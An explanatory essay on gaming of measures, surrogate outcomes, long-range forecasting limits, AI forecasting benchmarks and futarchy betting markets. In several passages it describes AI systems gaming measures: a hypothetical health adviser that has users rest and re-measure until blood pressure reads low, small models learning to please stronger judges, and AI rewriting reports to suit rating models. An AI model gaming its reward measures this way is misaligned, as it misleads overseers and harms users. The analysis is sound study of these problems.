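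The app recorded people's normal habits in some weeks and paid them to change one habit in others, for example by offering 3 shillings for each text message they sent in the evening. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behavior was to fake. According to the study's online appendix (2026), sending texts was far easier to fake than making calls. The estimates imply that paying a typical participant one cent per text would produce about 29 extra texts a week, but paying one cent per call would produce only about 2 extra calls. Complex patterns, such as how much the length of someone's calls varied, were harder to fake than simple averages.

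The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income. For the standard rule, they assumed that people would behave as they did in normal weeks. For the robust rule, they chose weights that would be accurate after people had responded to them, like the weight of 0.59 in the clinic example. The robust rule therefore relied less on behaviors that were easy to fake.

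In the final test, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were high earners or had some other characteristic. Some participants knew only that, while others also saw the exact formula, with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. Revealing the formula reduced the standard rule's performance by 23% and the robust rule's by 9.3%. The robust rule's loss was therefore 59% smaller, but this estimate is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 19 points.

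Making the rule robust seems to sacrifice little accuracy. For income, the researchers' model predicts a typical error of $3.58 for the robust rule and $3.57 for the standard one when both are secret. When both are public, it predicts $3.59 for the robust rule and $3.88 for the standard one. The researchers also tried a cheaper method, which estimated how hard it is to fake behavior from people's answers to hypothetical questions. The resulting rule had a predicted error of $3.64 when public, so most of the benefit might be available without an experiment.

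This is good evidence that a rater who understands how hard it is for people to fake each behavior can publish a rule and still get useful answers. But the stakes were small, with average weekly payments similar to a typical phone loan of about $5, and participants mostly had to change their habits by hand. An AI assistant that sent texts and made calls by itself would make both almost effortless to fake, and the rater would have to measure that difficulty again. People also differed widely in how easily they could game the rules, mostly for reasons the researchers couldn't observe. Frankel and Kartik expect information to be lost when people differ in this way.

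### What helps the rater?

The Kenya results support using signals that are hard to fake, such as received calls or a long payment history. Random audits can make faking any signal less worthwhile. Suppose a rater audits each clinic with probability p and fines it F per point of inflation found. A clinic's optimal inflation falls from bc to c(b − pF), or to zero if pF is at least b. With b = 0.5 and a fine of 2.5 per point, auditing 10% of clinics lowers the reports in the earlier example to 5.25 and 5, so clinic A is ahead again. Auditing 20% ends the inflation.

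Audits have an advantage over giving the report less weight, because a clinic that really improves still gains the full 0.5 per point. But audits work only if an auditor can find the truth and the rater can collect the fine. Neither would have been easy with the mortgages, since the lenders' reports were mostly true.

Using several measures reduces inflation if each one takes separate work to inflate. If the rater spreads the same total weight over four measures, a clinic gains only a quarter as much from inflating any one of them, and its average inflation falls to a quarter of what it would be with one measure. This protection disappears if one action inflates all four. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim 2020) gives the example of testing students in more subjects, which doesn't reduce cheating if they can cheat on every test. Similarly, a clinic may be able to inflate every measure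 at once by having an AI rewrite its whole report to suit the rating model.

Secrecy also helps for a while, because people can't target a measure they don't know about. But Manheim points out that they can work it out by seeing who gets rewarded, so secret measures work best when the rater uses them once and then replaces them, like exam questions. People also have to understand the underlying goal, or the rewards will seem arbitrary. As a compromise, the rater can announce the measures but choose their weights afterwards, perhaps at random. This makes gaming any one measure risky, but people may consider it unfair, and whoever chooses the weights can abuse that power.

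Raters can't always keep a rule secret. EU law requires organizations to give people meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. AI probably also reduces how long a rule stays secret, since a company could train its own copy of a rating model on past ratings and test its reports on the copy.

### When both sides have the same AI

In the clinic example, we can treat access to AI as an increase in c. If an assistant raises clinic A's c from 1 to 4, A matches clinic B, and at b = 0.5 A reports 7 and B reports 6. Reports are then more inflated than before, but the ranking is right. If AI instead makes both clinics four times better at gaming, A reports 7 and B reports 12. To get the right ranking, the rater would have to cut b below 1/12, whereas before AI any b below 1/3 was low enough. So cheap and widely available AI might do less damage to ratings than AI that mostly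 helps those who were already good at gaming.

*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that making a measure harder to game, but not impossible, can increase gaming. If the measure sets a price, such as a wage or an interest rate, people will trust the improved measure more and attach more money to it. Suppose an improvement removes a third of the part that borrowers can game, and lenders then give the measure twice the weight. The reward for gaming becomes 2 × 2/3, or 4/3 of what it was. Gans and Kominers find that gaming increases in this way when most of the variation in the measure originally comes from gaming. If a market instead fills a fixed number of places by rank, making the measure harder to game never increases gaming.

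This matters for the optimistic argument, in which people rely more on measures as AI improves them. A hospital that bought an AI rating system because it was harder to game might also base larger payments on it. The adviser's list of recommended clinics would be safer in this respect if it had a fixed length.

### When gaming becomes real improvement

Responding to a measure can bring real improvement. An exam can lead students to study and learn more, and a clinic that wants credit for follow-up care may call its patients rather than invent the calls. Suppose the clinic earns b for each point its rating rises, and that gaining r points takes effort r²/(2k) through real improvement or r²/(2c) through faking. The clinic will then improve by bk points and fake another bc, so the real share of its response is k/(k + c). With k = 1 and c = 4, only 20% is real. If independent phone records make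 faking harder and cut c to 0.25, the real share rises to 80%, and the rater has good reason to increase b.

Raters can encourage this by scoring things that cause the outcome they want. But *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), another version of the Kenya paper, notes that scoring only those things can make predictions less accurate. A lender may predict repayment well from the apps on someone's phone, though installing those apps wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay. Whether to score such things depends on whether the rater mainly wants to sort people or to change what they do.

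Faking can even make a ranking clearer if those who deserve high scores also find it easiest to raise their scores. If clinic A had c = 4 and clinic B had c = 1, they would report 7 and 4.5 at b = 0.5, and the gap would grow from 1 point to 2.5. The 2020 version of the Kenya paper points out this possibility and compares it to the economist Michael Spence's theory of signaling, in which able people stand out because they can send a signal more easily than others can. A rater can't count on this, because skill at patient care may have little to do with skill at impressing a rating model.

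AI can raise both k and c. For example, it could help a clinic phone every patient who goes home, or help it write convincing notes of calls it never made.

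## Can forecasts replace outcomes that take decades to observe?

Phone records can show within a day whether a clinic called its patients. Finding out whether the calls helped the patients live longer takes years, even if nobody games the measurements. According to the optimistic argument, developers can score the health adviser now on a forecast of its users' survival and correct the forecasts as real results come in. Medical researchers and economists have long used simpler forecasts for the same purpose.

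### Early signs of late outcomes

A surrogate is an early sign that researchers use in place of a late outcome. Cancer trials, for example, often measure the size of tumors because survival takes too long to observe. A single surrogate can easily miss something, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one forecast. Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment, in which researchers know who got a treatment and can see the early signs but not the late outcome. The other is usually older and contains both the early signs and the outcome. From the older data, they estimate

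μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average outcome Y among people with early signs s and background x. They then calculate μ for everyone in the experiment. The estimated effect of the treatment is the average μ of the people who got it minus the average μ of those who didn't.

Suppose that 90% of users whose blood pressure is under control after six months live another ten years, compared with 80% of other users. If a new version of the adviser raises the share with controlled blood pressure from 50% to 70%, the index predicts that ten-year survival will rise from 85% to 87%.

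The key assumption, called surrogacy, is

P(Y | S, X, W = 1) = P(Y | S, X, W = 0),

where W is 1 for people who got the treatment and 0 for the rest. In other words, once researchers know someone's early signs and background, knowing whether she got the treatment doesn't help them predict her outcome. This fails if the treatment affects the outcome in some way that bypasses the early signs. The method also assumes comparability, which means that people with the same early signs and background have the same outcomes in both sets of data. Researchers can't test either assumption until they see the late outcomes of people in the experiment.

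### Nine years of results in eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-assistance program for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, a randomized trial in Riverside County assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set this result aside and tried to estimate the same effect from Riverside's early results, using the records of 13,725 people in three other places as the older data. The table shows their estimates in percentage points.

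| Quarters of early results | Early effect, taken at face value | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was very close to the true effect, while the early effect alone was almost twice the true effect. The program's effect faded over time, and the index allowed for this because records from the other places showed how long early jobs tended to last. The test is a little easier than it looks because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. But for the remaining 30 quarters, the results imply that the index would have predicted an average effect of about 5.0 points, close to the true figure of about 5.3.

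Because the nine years had already passed, the researchers could check the assumptions. With six quarters of early signs, surrogacy seemed to hold, but comparability did not, since people in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than similar people elsewhere. If that gap was the same for the treatment and control groups, it would cancel out when the researchers compared them, which may be why the estimate was still accurate. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The accuracy of the index depended almost entirely on surrogacy, which nobody could have checked at the time.

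### Aiming at the surrogate

Surrogacy can hold for past treatments and fail for new ones chosen because they improve the surrogate. Suppose that in older data, 90% of users with good blood pressure readings survived, compared with 80% of other users. Developers then reward the adviser for good readings, and it learns to have users rest and repeat the measurement until they get a low number. The share with good readings rises from 50% to 90%, so the index predicts 89% survival, but the true figure is still 85%. Among users with good readings, survival is now about 86%. Collecting more of the older data would not reveal the error, because the 90% figure was accurate for those users.

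Athey and colleagues give the example of judging advertisements by clicks. Clicks may predict purchases well when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, should reduce the error, unless clickbait increases that too.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows that a surrogate can fail disastrously even when nobody is trying to game it. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs flecainide and encainide suppress extra heartbeats. The trial began in 1987 to test whether the drugs also prevented deaths. It randomly assigned only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so the surrogate favored treatment for every patient. According to Journal Watch, a digest of medical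 research, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-on trial of a third drug also ended early because of excess deaths.

A more precise heart monitor would only have confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats. A broader index of patients' health might have failed too, because nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. A forecaster who understood the drugs might have done better, since earlier safety data had linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. But it took a trial that counted deaths to establish that the risk outweighed the benefit.

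### How often do early results mislead?

On online platforms, early results usually predict later ones better than they did for the heart drugs. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pooled what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities knew about experiments on changes such as new ranking algorithms. Most agreed that a change rarely helps in the short run but harms in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

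The exceptions are mostly in a few areas, including pricing and content quality. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar posts for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. This pattern should worry anyone who hopes to protect hard-to-measure goods such as quality.

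One expert described how a team can make a surrogate stop working. Past experiments may show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the team then sends users a notification every 7 days, activity on day 7 will rise without much effect on day 60. The experts generally thought that an index works well only for the types of changes used to build it. Its reported margin of error can also be too small, because the usual statistics don't include the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

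Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, though even a few are very useful for checking an index. By "long" they mean months or a couple of years, so their evidence doesn't show how often surrogates would mislead over a decade. Still, their conclusion qualifies the optimists' premise that late results can correct earlier scores. Survival data from people who used the adviser ten years ago can improve the index for today's adviser if both versions affect health in similar ways, but can't reveal harm from a kind of advice that no earlier version gave.

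### What no forecaster could know

A capable AI might do better than an index by reasoning about how each treatment works, as a good doctor would. But some systems are chaotic, which means that tiny errors in what a forecaster knows about the present grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, the forecast stays useful for

T = d · log₂(E/e)

days, where e is the error at the start and E is the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. With d = 2, data that are 1,000 times more accurate extend the forecast by 2 · log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Data that are a million times more accurate extend it by about 40 days.

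Heninger (2023) uses pinball to illustrate how small uncertainties limit prediction. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as a disk, so even a perfect understanding of the machine wouldn't help much to predict the ball's path after that. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses such examples to argue that performance on some tasks has a low ceiling, no matter how great the intelligence. It notes that detailed weather forecasts are worse than historical averages beyond about 10 days ahead.

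In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that for some systems the limit is stricter still. The atmosphere contains swirls of air of every size, and errors spread from small swirls to larger ones. The smaller the swirls, the faster this happens. Suppose errors take 5 days to spread from swirls half the size of the largest to the largest themselves, and each step further down takes 0.63 times as long as the one above it, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. The total time for an error to climb from the tiniest swirls to the largest is then

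5 + 5(0.63) + 5(0.63)² + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Measuring smaller and smaller swirls extends the forecast by less and less, and never beyond 13.5 days. Lorenz himself estimated a limit of two to three weeks for the atmosphere. The limit depends on errors in small swirls spreading to larger ones quickly enough. If errors took 5 days to spread from each size of swirl to the next, measuring ever smaller swirls could extend the forecast indefinitely.

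Coarse quantities may be predictable even when details are not. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day ten years from now, but July that year will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that forecasters can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence might do this better than people. But they add that in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably.

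This reply helps the health adviser's developers a great deal. Whether a particular user is alive in ten years may depend on a car crash, an infection or a mutation in a single cell. But if each of a million users independently has an 80% chance of surviving, the share who survive will almost certainly be within 0.1 percentage points of 80%. A pandemic or a new cancer drug would affect many users at once, so its effect would not average out. But it would affect users of both the old and new versions of the adviser, so the difference between the two groups, which is what the developers most need to know, might still be fairly predictable.

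In the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter suggested asking an AI for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. For example, a hospital can keep a defibrillator on every floor without knowing whose heart will stop. This is good advice for choosing actions, but it helps less with scoring them, because developers would still want to know which of two sensible plans saves more lives.

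Some facts are therefore neither merely hard to measure nor unmeasurable in principle. Whether a particular user will be alive in 2036 has a definite answer, which will be easy to find in 2036. But developers have to train the adviser in 2026, when there may be no way to find that answer, however capable their AI is. The optimistic argument needs to address whether AI can measure things in time, because AI may eventually measure everything that has a definite answer and still measure some of it too late to be useful.

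### How good are AI forecasters?

On questions that resolve within weeks or months, AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals from Metaculus, a forecasting site. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), although four of the professionals each outscored every bot.

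Other tests have had similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in August a bot led the Summer Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete.

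Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems may be copying betting-market prices. When GPT-4.5 could see these prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with an interest in the matter, but its objection is important here because no market exists for most of the health adviser's outcomes. A system that was good mainly at reading markets would be much less useful for forecasting them.

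The developers also need to forecast how many users would survive if the adviser recommended one treatment instead of another. This is a conditional question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at such questions. Experts at the institute thought that AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters.

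Even a good conditional forecast can reflect a correlation rather than an effect, as in the example of check-ups and survival. Conditional betting markets have the same problem. AI can adjust for many differences between people at once, but there is little evidence yet of how well this works. The institute is testing this adjustment with *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

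AI forecasters also seem weaker when the world is changing in unfamiliar ways. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, which it went on to do. A ten-year health forecast would have to allow for medical advances that are just as hard to foresee.

The tests provide little evidence about forecasts that far ahead, since a system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its predictions. Developers could test longer forecasts by training a model only on records from before 2016 and asking it to predict patients' health in 2026. This would be much more informative, but it would cover only treatments that existed in 2016. It also wouldn't show what happens once the adviser is rewarded based on the forecast. The adviser could then learn to give advice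 that the forecaster overrates, as small models learned to do with much more capable judges. The forecast might also change the outcome, as a clinic's rating can.

### Does AI research need feedback from the world?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the need for real results will limit AI research. Reed expects an AI that does AI research by itself, without leaving the data center, to get better mainly at its own benchmarks, whereas a common view is that it would soon surpass people at almost everything. Becoming good at something usually takes practice, and for most kinds of work AI companies have nothing for their models to practice on. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, but its material on running a company is mostly description and advice. Reed compares training on that material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

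Reed thinks more efficient learning wouldn't solve this, because no algorithm can learn from data that don't exist. Simulations wouldn't solve it either, because an isolated AI couldn't check whether they were accurate. Reed also suspects that some of the necessary information, such as what customers will choose when offered a new product, doesn't exist until people act. AI would therefore have to work throughout the economy to become good at most of what the economy does.

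Reed considers the best reply, which is that AI wouldn't need to know everything in advance if it could learn very quickly once it started working. Reed answers that researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing it on varied real problems. This seems too pessimistic. They could test a method on unfamiliar games, new areas of mathematics, or scientific data collected after the AI's training ended. People also learn jobs they had never practiced before starting. Such tests might leave out something important, but Reed doesn't show that they would. Progress in forecasting is also evidence against a strong version of the argument, because history provides many questions with known answers, and the bots nearly caught up with the professionals in about a year.

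Reed's argument is more convincing for slow outcomes, because learning faster doesn't make them arrive sooner. If a million people use the health adviser for one day, the developers get more than 2,700 years of combined experience but no ten-year results. An AI system that invented a drug to slow aging might test it on cells and mice within months and forecast its effect on people fairly well. But no one would know whether the drug adds ten years to people's lives until the first patients grew old.

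## Can betting markets measure a society's long-run welfare?

Nobody will know for decades whether a new drug lengthens lives, but people can bet on it today. The price of such a bet is a forecast, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can try to make money by correcting it. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson proposes futarchy, a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets determine which policies become law.

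Hanson argues that democracies often adopt policies that informed people know to be harmful, and that betting markets are better at collecting what people know. Such markets forecast US presidential elections better than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales 6 times out of 8. But votes and printer sales are easy to count, and the results arrive fairly soon.

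### How a bet would work

Suppose a country is deciding whether to let an AI health adviser prescribe drugs, and officials will later publish a welfare index that now stands at about 100. Two markets open, each with a contract that pays $1 for each point of the final index. Trades in the first count only if the country adopts the policy, and trades in the second count only if it rejects the policy.

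A trader buys a contract in the first market for $100. If the country adopts the policy, she gains $6 if the index comes out at 106 and loses $3 if it comes out at 97. If the country rejects the policy, the trade is void and she gets her $100 back. She therefore only has to consider futures in which the country adopts the policy. The price in this market estimates E[W | adopt], the average welfare W in those futures, and the price in the other market estimates E[W | reject].

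The policy becomes law if the first price is clearly higher. Hanson suggests the gap might have to stay at least twice the difference between buyers' and sellers' offers for two weeks. A weak or noisy signal would leave the existing law in place.

### Defining welfare decades ahead

Hanson calls the welfare measure GDP+. The simplest version is a weighted average of the square root of GDP in every future year, with weights that fall by a few percent a year. GDP has to quadruple to double a year's score, so extra output counts for less in a rich country. If the weights fall by 3% a year, the first 23 years get about half of the total weight, and all the years after the first century get only about 5%. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness, and could give violations of basic rights a large negative weight.

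Officials could never finish calculating an average over an endless future. One of Hanson's solutions is to stop after 20 years and add a term for welfare as officials define it then. The new definition could reflect what people had learned by then, but traders would partly be betting on politics. A policy that led a later government to choose a flattering definition would get a high price. Hanson would bar the markets from approving policies that substantially change how officials measure welfare, and courts would have to decide which policies those are.

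The price also can't reflect the chance that a policy destroys civilization, because nobody could collect on that bet. Hanson suggests that officials could include estimates of the risks the country has run so far.

Long bets also tie up money. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the forecasting site Manifold, points out that someone who can earn 4% in a savings account has little reason to correct a price if the bet will take years to pay off. Hanson would pay traders in something like shares of an index fund, so they keep earning the market's return while they wait. The reward for being right could still be small. If a price is 4% too low and the bet settles in 20 years, buying the contract adds only about 0.2% a year to the fund's return, and less if the market may call off the trade. A trader can sell earlier if others come to agree with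 her, but her profit then depends on their opinions instead of on welfare.

### A harmful policy with the higher price

The main objection to futarchy would apply even if traders were perfectly rational and officials measured welfare perfectly. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* imagines a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Suppose the bull would lower welfare by 2 points. Without it, welfare would be 110 in good times and 90 in bad times, and the two are equally likely. Suppose also that a country is more likely to approve such a monument when the economy is strong, so good times have a probability of 0.8 if it adopts the proposal and 0.2 if it rejects it. The contracts are then worth

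adopt: 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 90 − 2 = 104

reject: 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 90 = 94.

The market favors the bull by 10 points, although building it would reduce average welfare from 100 to 98. Traders may know the bull is wasteful and still be unable to profit from that knowledge, because anyone who sold adoption contracts for 98 would pay out 104 on average whenever the trades counted.

The check-up example had the same flaw, since check-ups predicted survival without improving it. Even a weak link between adoption and good times can mislead the market. If good times have probability a after adoption and 1 − a after rejection, the price for adoption exceeds the price for rejection by 20(2a − 1) − 2, which is positive whenever a is above 0.55. The same error can make a good policy look harmful. If a stimulus package would raise welfare by 2 points but countries mostly adopt one in bad times (a = 0.2),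 the price would be 96 for adopting it and 106 for rejecting it.

### The 2025 debate

Hanson had discussed this problem since 1999, and a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, stated it in general terms. The blogger Dynomight brought it wide attention in June 2025. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision, so that no official's private knowledge can affect the choice.

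A market could offer contracts on two coins, each paying $1 if its coin lands heads. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. When the market closes, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds all trades on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for coin B if they might learn which way it lands before the close. If they learn that it always lands heads, its price will rise and they will collect $1. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

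Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, with an announcement about coin B 24 hours before the close. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that such prices are misleading, but said the bias occurs only when new information arrives after traders set the price and before the decision. Bailey's prices were correct by the time the market closed. Hanson's remedy is to announce a short decision period in advance and let anyone with inside information trade during it. If everything relevant is already in the price, traders learn nothing more about the economy from the decision. In the bull example, *a* would be 0.5, and the prices would be 98 for adoption and 100 for rejection.

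Dynomight also described a version in which the bias lasts until the close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market ends immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer reveals coin B's nature. The two events are equally likely to come first, so a fair price U for coin B before either of them satisfies

U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41U),

which gives about 74 cents. If the market ends first, it picks the worse coin. Hanson would handle this by holding a market at each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option.

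*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that the market can create the bias by itself. Each trader knows only a little about the economy, so she can infer something about what the others know from the bull's approval. A shared belief that countries build bulls in good times can then sustain itself. This is possible, but the essay's model assumes the link between adoption and good times rather than deriving it from trading. Just before the close, a trader who can see that adoption is almost certain learns little from it, so the adoption price should fall towards 98.

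The price for rejection seems less reliable. If everyone expects refunds, nobody loses money by leaving it at 94. One commenter on Dynomight's post argued that such errors should fade once an option has a real chance of winning, because a buyer's bet might then not be refunded. A trader who knew that rejection was worth 100 could profit by buying until its price passed 98, which would change the decision. But she would need enough money to change the decision alone, or other traders who agreed with her. Hanson's remedy therefore probably removes much of the bias in busy markets but less in quiet ones.

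There is little evidence from practice. In the mid-2000s Ford ran markets on whether car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Features with low and middling market prices did worse than those prices implied. The essay suggests that traders assumed Ford would only test features with some hidden merit. But Ford later told the economists who studied the markets that it had never shown some of the features to customers, which could also explain the result.

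### Choosing at random

Random decisions break the link between a policy and the state of the economy, but making only a few decisions at random hardly reduces the bull's lead. If a coin flip decides 5% of cases, *a* falls from 0.8 to 0.785 and the lead shrinks from 10 points to 9.4. The bull loses only if the coin decides more than 83% of cases.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that the market approves, since canceling a planned change usually costs less than making an unwanted one. A reader asked whether traders would have to bet specifically on the random cases. In this example they would, because the ordinary rejection price would only rise from 94 to 94.6. Once the market has favored the bull, the probability of good times is 0.8 whether or not the bull is then randomly rejected, so traders should expect welfare of 104 if it goes ahead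 and 106 if it is randomly rejected. The bull's true effect is therefore to lower welfare by 2.

Theorists have also looked for a better way to pay forecasters. A scoring rule pays them according to their accuracy. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied markets in which the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, and proved that a trader can always gain by exaggerating.

For example, suppose the rejection contract is correctly priced at $100, while the adoption contract trades at $90 but is worth $99. Each adoption contract someone buys raises its price by $1. The last trader knows the true values. If she buys 9 contracts and raises the price to $99, the country still rejects the policy and she gets a refund. If she buys 11 and raises the price to $101, the country adopts the policy, even though rejecting it would be better. She has paid an average of $95.50 for contracts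 worth $99, so she makes 11 × $3.50 = $38.50.

The solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the payments by that chance. Suppose the country follows the higher price 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. If the trader stops at 99, the country adopts the policy in 1% of cases, and in those cases the market multiplies her gains and losses by 100. Her average profit is 9 × 4.5 = $40.50, which is more than the $38.50 she would still make by exaggerating. The same weighting corrects the prices of the bull, because it gives good and bad times equal influence on both contracts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) show in *Securities Based Decision Markets* how people could trade ordinary contracts in such a market and have the same expected payoffs as under a decision scoring rule.

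*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* concludes that no payment scheme can both reward causal knowledge and let anyone act on it. This seems too strong, since the country in the last example acts on the prices 99% of the time. Dynomight proved that no payment formula works when the market always cancels bets below a certain price, but the proof doesn't cover markets that sometimes go ahead with the unpopular option. The practical problems are still serious. A country would occasionally have to adopt a policy that it expected to do harm, and few governments would accept even a 1% chance of starting a war at random. Traders would also need enough money to cover losses 100 times larger than usual.

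### Can the rich buy a policy?

Hanson expects traders to defeat most manipulation. If they know that a company is buying contracts only to raise a price, they can sell to it at a profit. They will sometimes underestimate and sometimes overestimate how much it wants to raise the price, so on average it adds noise without shifting the price in its favor, and the chance to profit from it attracts better-informed traders. Hanson also argues that a market that decides important policies won't stay thinly traded, because people on both sides will want to trade in it. Laboratory experiments support the claim about manipulation, but Manifold's newsletter calls it "completely false," citing a recent study on Manifold's own site.

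A market's resistance to manipulation depends largely on whether manipulators lose money. Suppose a market settles only in a random 1% of cases, when a coin flip chooses between two contractors. In the other cases, officials see the prices and choose the contractor with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor that keeps its price high wins the work through the officials' choice in 79% of all cases, but its bets lose money in only 0.5%. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that the contractor could risk about 160 times the value of the work and still expect to profit. Multiplying the payments in the cases that settle would restore the expected loss, provided the contractor could pay the larger losses.

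*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines organizations that use the price of their own digital token as the measure of welfare. Someone who proposes a payment to themselves can afford to support the price, because they receive the whole payment while many token holders share the loss. Proposers can also leave out important details, so that skeptics are afraid to bet against them, or threaten to cause damage if the proposal fails. The essay concludes that people have to screen proposals, although the screeners could then favor their own proposals. One reader replied that these schemes may cost more than they appear to. If an organization accepted a deal that wasted 1–2% of its value, the reader would expect more such deals and would sell at a discount of 5–10%.

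### Who announces the result?

A trader can also profit by changing the figure that settles a bet. Polymarket, a large betting site, sends disputed results to a network called UMA, whose token holders vote on what happened. Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a small group of large holders often determines the outcome of these votes. One dispute was over whether the company Strategy had sold Bitcoin in May, which is a simple question of fact. A welfare index with terms for happiness and the environment would leave much more room for argument.

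Hanson would have several agencies measure welfare independently and use the median. If three agencies report 99, 100 and 101, inflating the highest figure leaves the median at 100. This protection is much weaker if all three use the same records. Hanson also thinks tampering is unlikely to bias a decision, because the tamperer would have to distort the index under one policy but not the other. The company behind the health adviser might be able to do this. If the country let the adviser prescribe drugs, the adviser's own records could become part of the health statistics, and the company could make those records look better. Traders who expected this would bid up the price for adoption.

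### What MetaDAO has shown

Cryptocurrency projects are the most active users of futarchy. MetaDAO, which operates on the Solana blockchain, opens two markets for each proposal, one on the price of the project's token if the proposal passes and one on its price if the proposal fails. At least a dozen teams have used its markets, according to Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts eight futarchies launched on MetaDAO, up from two in the previous quarter, with a total market value of $219 million. Trading on proposals rose from $205,000 to $3.6 million, less than 2% of that value.

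These markets don't have complete control. Blockworks notes that six people or groups hold keys to MetaDAO's administrative controls, and any three of them together can cancel or remove a proposal. Some partners, such as Jito and Drift, also kept a page on a site for ordinary token voting. In Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*, MetaDAO's pseudonymous founder, Metaproph3t, admits underestimating how hard it is to learn how futarchy works.

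MetaDAO shows that organizations can use betting markets to make real decisions, but growth in trading doesn't show that those decisions were better than a vote would have produced. Randomly rejecting some approved proposals and comparing the results would begin to test this. Even good results would be weak evidence about measuring long-run welfare because a token's price, unlike long-run welfare, is available at any moment and needs no panel of officials to measure it. The price also depends heavily on confidence, so a proposal that only signals confidence, such as building a monument to prosperity, may raise it. Such a monument might therefore be a reasonable purchase for a cryptocurrency project even if it would be a bad one for a country.

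Governments are a long way from trying this. Minnesota recently made prediction markets a crime, as Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson (2026) discuss in *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting*.

### Would AI traders change this?

AI would probably help most with thin trading. A person won't spend a week studying a local stadium proposal to make $50, but an AI system could study it for much less. Thousands of small markets could then have sensible prices. However, the bots that match professional forecasters still seem weaker at conditional questions.

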